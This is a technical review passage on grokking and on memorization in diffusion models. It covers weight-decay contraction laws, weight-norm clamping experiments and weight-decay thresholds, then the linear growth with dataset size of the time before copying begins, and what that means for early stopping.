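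The paper's predictions for these two moduli are about 1,000 and 1,680 updates, which imply a rate of 0.002 instead of 0.00141. With either rate, the predicted delay changes by a factor of 1.7 between the two moduli, while the measured delay changes by a factor of 3.6. Across the 49 runs of this sweep, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91, which shows that they rise and fall together but not that they change by the same amount. The team reports a slope of 1.08 between predicted and measured delays, while the averages for the seven moduli give about 2.2.

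Multiplication modulo 97 shows the same problem. Its delay was about 3.5 times as long as for addition. The paper attributes this to a larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio was only about 20% larger.

One seed at modulus 97 took 1,200 updates to memorize, while the others took 800. By then weight decay had reduced its squared norm to 2,256, compared with about 3,900 for the rest. The law therefore predicted a shorter delay for this seed, but its delay was 1,000 updates, the same as the average of the other nine. This is weak evidence against the law, since it comes from a single run and the recorded times are all multiples of 200 updates.

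The paper also compares its fitted rate with the wrong baseline. It uses ηλ = 0.001 as the rate at which V should shrink and concludes that AdamW speeds up the contraction by 41%. But weight decay alone should shrink V at a rate of 2ηλ, or 0.002, so the contraction under AdamW was slower than under weight decay alone. That makes sense, because the gradient keeps rebuilding the weights that produce the training answers.

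The team used the law to predict, at the moment of memorization, the delay before generalization. The average error over 60 seeds was 35%. That is accurate enough to plan how long to train, but influences other than the norm could still affect the delay substantially.

### Why plain SGD failed

The team also trained five networks with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Their weights shrank almost to zero, and none of them memorized the training data. All five networks trained with AdamW at the same settings generalized.

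The size of the updates probably explains this. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, so a weight can receive a substantial update even when its gradient is small. SGD's updates shrink with the gradient, and here weight decay outweighed them from the start.

Truong and colleagues conclude that grokking requires an optimizer that can separate memorizing from contraction. One combination of settings is too little evidence for such a general claim, and Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Researchers could test the claim by raising the learning rate η and lowering the weight decay λ by the same factor, which keeps the contraction rate the same but makes the gradient stronger relative to weight decay.

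### A law with a different constant

In May 2026, much the same team published a revised version, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. Here a network generalizes when its squared norm first falls to a threshold V★:

T_grok − T_mem ≈ log(V_mem/V★) / (2cηλ)

The constant c corrects for AdamW. It was about 0.24 for one-layer transformers, so at ηλ = 0.001 the squared norm shrinks by about 0.0005 per update, roughly a third of the rate in the March paper.

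Much of the difference probably comes from how the team fitted the curves. In March they fitted an exponential decay towards a floor above zero, and in May they fitted one towards zero. When a curve flattens out above zero, the May fit gives a lower rate, as the May paper explains. The endpoints also differ. V_post is the squared norm after generalization, about 300 at modulus 97, while V★ is the squared norm when test accuracy rises, about 2,500. The constants from the two papers are therefore not interchangeable. With the May values of V_mem = 11,900, V★ = 2,501 and c = 0.252, the formula gives about 3,100 updates at ηλ = 0.001.

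The team calibrated the formula on one setting and used it to predict 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The average error was 17.7%, about as large as the variation between seeds, although the delays differed by up to a factor of 41. These runs mainly test the factor 1/(ηλ), because the modulus and the architecture stayed the same. When the team included other moduli and architectures, the average error rose to 23%, and at modulus 53, which has the smallest table, it was 67%.

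The delay should be proportional to log(V_mem/V_post), but a regression on the norm ratio alone gave an exponent of −0.91 instead of +1. This fit explained only 8% of the variance, so it shows little except that the norm ratio is a poor predictor when other settings also vary.

In the May paper, Truong and colleagues also measured the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorization. In six runs that generalized, test accuracy rose when this angle was about 47°. The weight norm settled about four times faster than the angle, so the change in direction may be the slower part of the process.

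In three further runs, they froze the norm at its value at memorization, and in another three they switched off weight decay at that point. None of these six runs generalized, and their angles stayed near 12°. All three unmodified runs generalized. In this set-up, then, weight decay contributes to generalization and also seems to help the weights change direction.

The March and May papers and the later experiment with a fixed norm are preprints from one small, overlapping group of researchers, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another.

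### Holding the norm fixed

In June 2026, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* examined what happens when a network's weight norm can't shrink. The main experiment used two-layer MLPs trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, with 16 seeds per setting. Unmodified networks reached 90% test accuracy when their weight norm had fallen to about 54.6. The researchers then trained copies from the same starting weights on the same data. From a point after memorization, they rescaled all the weights after every update to hold the total norm at a chosen value.

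| Norm relative to 54.6 | Weight norm | Median T_grok at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at all of these norms, but the time to generalize grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by 54.6, so each increase of 0.1 in ρ about doubled the time. Above roughly ρ = 1.25, the growth was slower than exponential. The exponent was nearly the same for four moduli between 41 and 71, but about twice as large for a one-layer attention model without LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a network's internal activity.

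This is consistent with the logarithm in the contraction law. The law describes how long a shrinking norm takes to reach a certain value, while the clamping experiment measures how long learning takes at a fixed norm. With ηλ = 0.001, starting an unclamped run with a norm 30% higher should add about 260 updates, since weight decay soon removes the excess. Holding the norm 30% above 54.6 added almost 24,000 updates.

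Both results could hold in the same run. If the rule forms very slowly at large norms and quickly at small ones, a network will make little visible progress until weight decay has reduced its norm, and that reduction will account for most of the delay. A single rescaling should then hardly matter. The researchers found that rescaling the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the usual norm at generalization, changed the median time by a factor of only about 1.2.

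The exponential may also explain why no network generalized after the May team froze its norm. The frozen norm was more than twice the norm at which unmodified networks generalized, so generalizing could have taken far longer than the run lasted. Similarly, if the clamping study had stopped after 20,000 updates, its networks at ρ = 1.30 would have appeared never to generalize.

Larger weights probably don't delay generalization only by making each update relatively smaller, though that would be the simpler explanation. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time to generalize by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, while raising the weight norm by about half lengthened it 19-fold at η = 0.001.

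Clamping gave the same speed-up as stronger weight decay at norms below 54.6, so only the delays at larger norms are evidence of a separate effect.

The results also depend on the architecture. LayerNorm makes the size of many weights irrelevant to the output, and in networks that used it, the total norm no longer had a consistent value at generalization. Only the norm of the final layer did, and clamping any single group of weights had a weak effect. Most transformers have a normalization layer like this, so the total norm is hard to use as a general measure of their progress.

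### Other theories with the same timescale

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the time to generalize can be proportional to 1/(ηλ) even in linear regression, where the features never change. This scaling therefore doesn't prove that a network is moving from memorizing examples to learning a rule.

A linear model with more weights than training examples has directions in weight space that the training data don't determine. The gradient of the training loss is zero along these directions, so only weight decay changes the model's random initial weights there. Each update multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. These weights don't affect the training error, but they add to the test error. The model can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalize only after weight decay has shrunk them, which takes a time proportional to 1/(ηλ).

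*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that delayed generalization can occur in ridge regression trained by gradient descent. The proof bounds the test error by the sum of three terms: how far training still is from its final solution, the difference between the test error and twice the training error at that solution, and twice the training loss at that solution, including the weight penalty. The third term is small only if weight decay is weak enough, so weak weight decay can be necessary for a low final error even though it delays generalization.

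Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive the same timescale for networks that do learn features. They consider networks trained with squared error and an added penalty on the squared weights. As in the efficiency model, the penalty leaves some training error after every training answer is right. For a network with one hidden layer, the fraction of a pattern that remains unlearned is

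2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how strongly the current features can express that pattern, and λ is in suitably normalized units. With λ = 0.001, a well-represented pattern with Λ = 0.1 keeps about 2% of its error, and a poorly represented one with Λ = 0.001 keeps 67%.

At first, the network poorly represents the rotations that solve modular addition, so much of their error remains. This error strengthens the features that express the rotations. Stronger weight decay leaves more error, so these features grow faster. Weight decay therefore drives the learning of the rule directly, as well as removing the memorizing solution.

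When weight decay is weak, the theory's equation for Λ can be solved exactly. Let r₀ be the strength of a rotation after the initial fit, as a share of its final strength, and r the share needed for generalization. The number of updates is then

log((1 − r₀²)/(1 − r²)) / (4ηλ)

At ηλ = 0.001, the rotation takes about 410 updates to grow from 10% to 90% of its final strength, and about 980 to grow from 10% to 99%. Stronger weight decay lowers the final strength, so the rotation must reach a larger share of it before the network generalizes. Above a critical weight decay, the rotation can't become strong enough for that, and still stronger decay keeps the network from fitting its training data.

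Pracher and colleagues tested this on modular addition with an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays for MLPs and a 42 × 45 grid for transformers. They report that the time to generalize scaled as 1/(ηλ) in both, although the transformer doesn't satisfy one of the theory's assumptions. They derive the result by following one rotation at a time and assuming that its error always helps it grow, so the theory simplifies how a real network learns. They also point out that the timescale alone can't distinguish their explanation from linear regression. Their paper, too, is a preprint.

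### Thresholds in weight decay

When training time is limited, weight decay λ appears to have a minimum below which the network doesn't generalize, just as dataset size D does. In the contraction law, this minimum is log(norm ratio) divided by the product of the learning rate η and the number of updates available after memorization. Training ten times as long lowers it about tenfold.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, looked for such a threshold in four-layer transformers trained on half of the addition table modulo 97. In 210 runs, the share of networks that generalized rose from near zero to almost all of them as the weight decay λ increased, and the midpoint of a fitted curve was λ = 0.0158. The time to generalize fell from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 epochs at λ = 2.

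If the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ, it would be about 6,900 epochs at λ = 0.0158. Verma's follow-up runs lasted 10,000 epochs, so the threshold is near the weight decay below which generalization would take too long to observe. The threshold isn't good evidence that weaker weight decay never leads to generalization.

Verma also fitted the time above the threshold as (λ − 0.0158)^(−0.757). This formula makes the time infinite at the threshold, but Verma fitted it to only four values of weight decay and treated 0.0158 as exact.

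The threshold also changed with the task and the architecture, so none of the measured values is a general minimum. It was 0.0077 for the same transformer on four operations taken together, 0.051 for an MLP, and about 0.014 for Mamba, an architecture that processes its input step by step without attention. Kataria put a similar boundary near λ = 1 for other MLPs.

In the March paper by Truong and colleagues, no network generalized at λ = 0.01 within 15,000 updates. They attribute this to the lack of a gap between V_mem and V_post. But V_post is the squared norm at the end of the run, which had already fallen from about 14,700 to 11,900. The law implies a wait of more than 100,000 updates at this λ, so the norm was probably still falling when the run ended.

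Too much weight decay can prevent networks from generalizing. In the same sweep, only three of ten seeds generalized at λ = 2, taking more than 40,000 updates on average, and none did at λ = 5. Verma's networks still generalized quickly at λ = 2 but collapsed at λ = 10, where all the attention heads produced identical patterns. The spectral theory predicts such upper limits, but their values, like that of the lower threshold, depend on the network.

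Generalization doesn't always last. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, and four of them, all with weight decay (λ) of at least 0.5, generalized and then stopped, although the dataset hadn't changed. Varma and colleagues never saw this in their long runs. Verma used only five seeds per setting, too few to establish how the risk depends on weight decay.

### Why the measured exponents differ from −1

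The contraction law predicts an exponent of −1 for both λ and η. The measured values vary a lot.

| Study | What it measured | Exponent for λ | Exponent for η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, March | T_grok, lowest against highest setting | −0.78 | −1.6 |
| Truong and colleagues, March | Approximate delay, λ = 0.1 against 1 | −1.1 | Not available |
| Truong and colleagues, May | Regression across runs | −1.26 | −1.02 |
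| Verma | Epochs to generalize, λ = 0.1 against 2 | −0.86 | Not varied |
| Kataria | T_grok across 297 runs | −0.64 | −0.50 |

Kataria's exponents are shallower than the law predicts by the widest margin, for several likely reasons. T_grok includes the time to memorize, which alone changed the λ exponent from about −1.1 to −0.78 in the table of weight decays above. The power-law fit also omits unfinished runs, mostly slow ones at small λ and η, which flattens both slopes. Finally, the fit includes runs with little or no delay, to which a law about leaving a memorized solution shouldn't apply.

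The extended version of Kataria's formula supports the view that weight decay has less effect on the time to generalize when networks train on more data. Because the formula includes an interaction between D and λ, the exponent for λ is about 0.45 closer to zero with 97% of the table than with 30%. With nearly all the data, networks generalize almost at once, and weight decay has little memorization to undo.

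These reasons don't explain why the exponent for η was −1.6 in one study and −0.50 in another. The learning rate also controls how fast the network learns the rule, how noisy its updates are and where the norm settles, so treating it only as part of the product ηλ is probably too simple. Still, 1/(ηλ) is a fair rule of thumb for networks that memorize first and train with moderate weight decay.

### Where dataset size enters

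The contraction law has no term for D, so more data can change the predicted delay only by changing the norms or the rate of contraction. In the sweeps on modular arithmetic, more data made generalization faster, but the change in norms seems to predict a longer delay. Varma and colleagues found that memorizing needs more weight norm as D grows, while the generalizing solution does not. If the squared memorizing norm is proportional to D, doubling the dataset should add about 350 updates to the delay at ηλ = 0.001.

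This conflict is an inference from separate experiments. None of these studies reports the norms, the contraction rate and the delay together while changing only D.

Part of the conflict may come from comparing two different norms. Varma and colleagues compared trained networks at equal logits, while the contraction law uses the norm when a network reaches 99% training accuracy. In the March experiments by Truong and colleagues, this second norm, V_mem, fell from 5,366 to 3,207 as the modulus rose from 53 to 127 and the number of training examples grew almost sixfold. The networks took about four times as long to memorize the larger datasets, which gave weight decay more time to act before the delay began. They may also have learned part of the rule by then.

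In that case the law would correctly predict a shorter delay, but the norm ratio accounts for only a 1.7-fold drop, while the delay fell 3.6-fold. Those runs also changed the table along with the number of examples.

Kataria suggests that D controls how far the norm has to fall. In 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm at generalization was typically 42% of the norm at memorization. But *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that the norm at generalization varied by only 1 to 2% as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. If D changes how far the norm falls, it must do so mainly by changing the starting norm, which did not predict T_grok at all in Kataria's 14 runs. The speed at which the norm fell did predict T_grok, but η and λ set that speed, and they also varied across those runs.

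More plausibly, D changes how much learning remains while the norm is falling. In the linear model with 1,000 weights, 500 examples leave 500 directions undetermined, and 900 examples leave 100. If the starting weights are spread evenly over all directions, the larger dataset begins with a fifth of the leftover error and needs about 800 fewer updates to reach the same error at ηλ = 0.001, although weight decay works at the same rate in both cases. In the spectral theory, a larger dataset could have a similar effect by making the rotations stronger at the end of the initial fit, but the theory's simplified equations don't specify how that strength depends on D.

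Varying only the training fraction, with the modulus, η and λ fixed, would show how much of the effect the contraction law can explain. Researchers would need to record the norm at memorization and at generalization, along with its rate of decline, in every run, then compare the predicted delay with the measured one. A stricter test would hold the norm at the same value for every dataset size. If networks with more data still generalized sooner, dataset size would have to act through something other than the total weight norm. The clamping study's method would allow this test, but its main experiment used only one training fraction, 40%.

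## Diffusion models, which generalize first and memorize later

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, generalize before they memorize, the reverse of the order in the grokking experiments. They first learn to produce good new images, then start to reproduce their training images if training on a small dataset continues long enough. More data slows memorization here too, and copying begins after a training time roughly proportional to D, the number of training examples.

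### Why a perfect fit reproduces training images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the network receives images with varying amounts of random noise added and predicts that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Its predictions amount to an estimate of the score, the direction in which a small change to a noisy image raises its probability fastest.

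For a finite training set, the prediction with the lowest training loss has an exact formula. Leaving aside a rescaling of the images, the best estimate of the original behind a noisy image x is a weighted average of the D training images, in which image xᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the strength of the noise in each pixel. The memorizing predictor in linear regression weights its stored tasks in the same way.

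At high noise, many training images have similar weights, and their average is a blur. At low noise, one image gets nearly all the weight. For example, if two training images of 1,024 pixels differ by 0.2 in every pixel, and noise of strength 0.1 is added to the first, the second image's weight is about e^(−2,000) times the first's. A network that follows this formula to the last step of generation therefore ends on a training image, so the formula is called the memorizing solution. The generalizing solution is the score of the distribution the training images came from, and its training loss is slightly higher.

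To detect copying, researchers compare each generated image with its two nearest training images. If the nearest is less than a third as far away as the second nearest, the generated image counts as a copy. For example, distances of 3 and 12 indicate a copy. Another sign of memorization is that the loss on held-out images starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling.

### The window between good samples and copies

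Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 face photographs from the CelebA dataset, converted to greyscale and reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They used a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions, with about 4 million parameters in the main runs. They trained it by gradient descent with momentum, using batches of up to 512 images and at least 2 million updates. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured the share that were copies of training images. They also measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples.

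Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 updates, whatever the size of the dataset. The network began to copy training images after about 300 updates per image, so the onset of memorization was proportional to the number of training images, D. For 1,024 images, this rule predicts an onset near 307,000 updates. In a run with that many images, the network produced no copies at 190,000 updates, but by 1.62 million, 47% of its images were copies.

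These two numbers show what happens when the dataset grows tenfold:

| Training images D | Good samples from | Copies from | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 100,000 updates | 100,000 updates | None |
| 1,000 | 100,000 updates | 300,000 updates | 200,000 updates |
| 10,000 | 100,000 updates | 3,000,000 updates | 2,900,000 updates |

Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 images delays copying tenfold but doesn't change the time needed to produce good samples, so the useful window between the two becomes more than 14 times longer. At about 330 images, the two times are equal and the window disappears. The same condition defines the kinetic threshold K*, except that here T_mem would have to mean the start of memorization, not its completion.

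Bonnaire and colleagues varied the width of the U-Net by a factor of four, from 1 to 16 million parameters. Doubling the width roughly halved both the time to reach good samples and the time to start memorizing, so the dataset size at which the two times are equal hardly changed. That may not hold for other networks. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), wider models reached good samples slightly later but memorized much sooner. A network of width 4,096 memorized more than 95% of its data within 4,000 epochs, while one of width 256 had memorized barely 10% after 100,000.

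Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the network, memorization should never appear, because the network has too few parameters to represent the formula for all the training images. Bonnaire and colleagues found the smallest face datasets that gave no copies after one, three and eight times the training time needed for good samples, but they did not measure the permanent threshold directly. The linear law predicts sizes of about 330, 1,000 and 2,700 images for these three training times. The team expects the boundary to stop rising with longer training once it reaches the limit set by the network's capacity. In the longest run, with 32,768 images, training and test losses were still close after 11 million updates. But the linear law predicts copies only from about 9.8 million updates, so this result could reflect either a permanent limit or a long delay.

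### The same law on other images and on text

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the linear law with much larger networks. They trained U-Nets of about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the generated images for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. They defined the onset of memorization as the time when the gap between validation and training loss passed a fixed threshold. This time grew as a power of D with an exponent close to 1.

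They also fit the law to runs with at most 2,048 images and used it to predict the onset for 16,384 images to within 12%. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to all the runs would be, since the largest dataset was eight times the size of any used in the fit.

The law also held when Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and when they trained a diffusion model on text. The text model had about 165 million parameters and learned to fill in masked characters in Wikipedia extracts. They trained it on sets of 64 to 1,024 sequences, and it eventually reproduced some sequences with only a few wrong letters.

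Marion and Wu confirmed the linear onset of memorization on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (May 2026), using the same range of dataset sizes. They also varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004. Memorization came less than 40 times sooner at the highest rate than at the lowest, although it would have come 40 times sooner if the learning rate only set the speed of training. Higher learning rates also gave better samples before memorization began, so they changed what the network learned as well as how fast it learned.

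### Whether repeated exposure explains the law

With a fixed batch size, the number of updates before memorization could grow linearly with dataset size simply because a network memorizes each image after a fixed number of passes. In the main CelebA runs with more than 512 images, 300 updates per image correspond to about 150,000 passes at every dataset size D.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation by using the whole training set for every update, so that one update was one pass. Between 128 and 512 images, the onset still grew in proportion to D, so it came after more passes through a larger dataset. That range is narrow, but the result also held for simulated data, with D between 256 and 4,096. In that experiment, a network with about 100,000 parameters learned to generate points from two clusters in eight dimensions. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam made both stages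 much faster but preserved the linear law.

Favero and colleagues reached the same conclusion by varying the batch size in a network with one hidden layer. With 128 training points, the onset came after the same number of updates whether each batch contained 8 points or all of them.

Marion and Wu found the opposite. In their U-Nets, doubling the batch size between 16 and 128 images halved the number of updates before memorization, so the number of passes through the training set stayed roughly constant. If this pattern held up to full batches, the number of updates before memorization would no longer depend on D, contrary to the CelebA result.

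Larger batches may reduce the number of updates needed only while gradient noise limits learning. Noise could be the limit for large U-Nets trained with small batches, but not for full-batch training or for a small network with a low learning rate. The obvious test is to train one U-Net at batch sizes ranging from small to full, but no experiment described here does this. The linear law is well supported for training at a fixed batch size, but its explanation is less certain.

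### Deriving the linear law

In theory, memorization slows down because gradient descent learns patterns shared by many examples quickly and patterns specific to one example slowly.

Bonnaire and colleagues derived this in a random-features model, a two-layer network with fixed random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. The network has p hidden units, and its training data are D random points, each a list of q numbers. The output is linear in the trained weights, so the loss is quadratic and the course of training has an exact solution.

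In that solution, the error splits into separate directions, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate. The rate depends on an eigenvalue Λ, which measures how strongly the hidden units' responses to the noisy training data vary along that direction:

learning time ∝ (p/q) / Λ

The remaining step is to find the eigenvalues. For large networks with p much greater than D and D much greater than q, random matrix theory gives two groups that matter:

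- About q directions have eigenvalues of order p/q. Their learning time doesn't depend on D. Learning them lowers both the training loss and the test loss.
- About D directions have eigenvalues of order p/D. Their learning time is proportional to D/q. Learning them lowers the training loss but raises the test loss.

Doubling D therefore doubles the time to memorize and leaves the time to generalize unchanged. In this model, D = p is also the size above which the network can no longer memorize, although some overfitting remains. The derivation assumes Gaussian data and fixed features, so by itself it doesn't show that a U-Net should follow the same law.

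Favero and colleagues give a more general argument for kernel regression, which describes a network in the lazy regime. They split the exact formula's score into the score of the true distribution and a remainder that depends on the particular training set. At low noise, the remainder is concentrated around the training points and pulls nearby points toward them. To memorize, the network has to learn these small local patterns, which they call scorelets.

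Each training point carries 1/D of the weight in the training loss, so the error around it produces only a weak push on the network. A scorelet's typical eigenvalue is then proportional to σ^ν/D, where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is, and

memorization time ≳ D/σ^ν

For networks with ReLU activations in the lazy regime, ν is 1, so halving the noise strength doubles the time. Experiments on networks with one hidden layer matched the predicted dependence on D and σ, even when the features could change during training. The formula is a lower bound on the time taken by the slowest part of learning a scorelet, so some memorization could start earlier. The argument also implies that an image appearing ten times in the dataset would be memorized about ten times sooner, because it carries ten times the weight.

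The constant in the law also depends on the data. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) again derives a window that grows linearly with D, and studies how its length depends on the variety within each class.

In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trace the slow directions to the way diffusion training, unlike ordinary supervised learning, shows the network each image many times with different noise, so that its inputs form a cluster around every training image. They analysed a dataset with m fixed noisy versions of each image. The general patterns have eigenvalues of order Dm/q and the memorizing ones have eigenvalues of order m. Learning time is proportional to Dm/(qΛ), where Λ is the eigenvalue, so m cancels and the times are of order 1 for the general patterns and D/q for the memorizing ones. When m = 1, the memorizing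 group doesn't exist.

Penalizing only the memorizing directions suppressed copying in U-Nets whose features changed during training. This is much better evidence that those directions cause memorization than a matching power law is.

### What the network learns before it memorizes

Although the training time needed to reach good samples doesn't depend on training set size, Marion and Wu found that larger training sets gave better samples before memorization. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar to measure how much of a rule the network learns.

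The grammar builds each string as a tree. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these expands into two more, and after three levels the string has eight symbols. Each symbol comes from a set of 16 and has four possible expansions. Learning the rules up to level ℓ takes roughly

16 × 4^(ℓ+1)

examples, or about 4,096 for all three levels. With 256 strings, the network produced valid strings only once it was copying them from the training set. With 4,096 or 16,384, it reached an error rate below 15% on new strings before it began to memorize.

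A deeper grammar had five levels and three expansions per symbol. From the lowest level to the highest, it requires about 144, 432, 1,296, 3,888 and 11,664 examples. A network trained on 1,024 strings learned the lowest two levels before memorizing. Its output followed the top two levels only when it copied training strings. A long window before memorization therefore helps only if the dataset contains enough information to learn the rule.

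Even this partial learning isn't specific to the training examples. Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and had both generate images from the same starting noise. Before memorization began, the images were nearly identical. Afterwards, each network's images moved towards its own training set.

### Why the order is the reverse of grokking

In grokking, the network memorizes first because that is faster, and weight decay can later push it towards the general rule. In a diffusion model, the general patterns are faster to learn, but memorizing gives a lower training loss. The network therefore generalizes first, and further training moves it towards memorizing if it has enough capacity. The same sequence occurs for the same reasons when in-context learning on Markov chains fades.

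The difference in speed probably comes from the data. Learning just the blurred shapes and common colours that recur across thousands of images already helps a diffusion model remove noise, while learning part of the rule for modular addition helps much less.

More data slows memorization both on modular addition, where it helps remove the grokking delay, and in diffusion models. A diffusion model learns general patterns before it memorizes, unless the dataset is very small, and more data postpones the point at which the network starts to lose those patterns.

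### Stopping before memorization

A network that groks may need to train long after it has fitted its data, while a diffusion model should stop after its samples become good and before it starts copying training examples. The latest safe stopping time grows with the dataset size D.

Because the onset of memorization grows linearly with dataset size, researchers can estimate it with little compute. They can train on a few small subsets, record when the validation loss separates from the training loss, and extrapolate to the full dataset. When Favero and colleagues trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and stopped at the onset, the model reached an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies of training images.

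The constant has to be measured again for each set-up. The CelebA networks trained for about 300 updates per image before copying. When Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 8,192 images, they chose an early stopping point of 8,192 updates, or one per image. With 16 images per batch, that is 16 passes through the data, compared with 150,000 for the CelebA networks. The CelebA rule would therefore not have given a useful stopping point for Stable Diffusion. A difference is expected, because the Stable Diffusion run started from a trained model and used a different network and optimizer.

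Image quality scores such as FID are a poor guide to when to stop training. Marion and Wu found that FID was nearly the same whether they compared generated images with training or test images, even after the model had begun copying training images. In a run with 2,048 images, FID also improved, worsened and improved again. They could not explain this pattern, and they did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection. It is safer to track the gap between training and validation loss or to search directly for copies.

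Marion and Wu argue that early stopping and the linear law largely explain why diffusion models trained on large datasets don't memorize. This is convincing for most images, since the predicted onset of memorization soon exceeds any realistic amount of training as the dataset grows. But large image generators reproduce some of their training images, as Bonnaire and colleagues note. The predicted onset is for the dataset as a whole, and a model may memorize repeated or otherwise easily memorized images earlier, so stopping before the onset can't guarantee that the model copies nothing.

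### Classifiers and language models

The linear law does not apply directly to classifiers. A diffusion model that reaches its lowest training loss can only copy its training examples, but a classifier can fit every training label and still classify new examples correctly, as grokked networks do. The analysis by Urfin and colleagues supports this distinction, because ordinary supervised learning corresponds to m = 1, where the slow memorizing directions are absent.

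*Memorization in image classification* found that classifiers needed fewer passes per photograph as D grew, even when the batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset. In diffusion models trained on full batches, the number of passes instead rose in proportion to D. Near-linear growth in updates at a fixed batch size can therefore have different causes.

Classifiers trained with partly wrong labels also generalize first and memorize later. As in diffusion models, memorizing lowers their training loss further than learning the general pattern can.

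The evidence for language models is closer but still limited. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) compares diffusion transformers with GPT-style models, which predict the next token. Small GPT-style models memorized sooner than small diffusion models on the same amount of data, and a larger GPT-style model sooner still. In both types, the time before memorization began grew roughly as D^1.0 to D^1.1, so near-linear growth doesn't require training on noisy inputs. However, the exponent would be the same at a fixed batch size if memorization required a fixed number of passes over each example, so this result doesn't show that language models memorize through the mechanism derived for diffusion.
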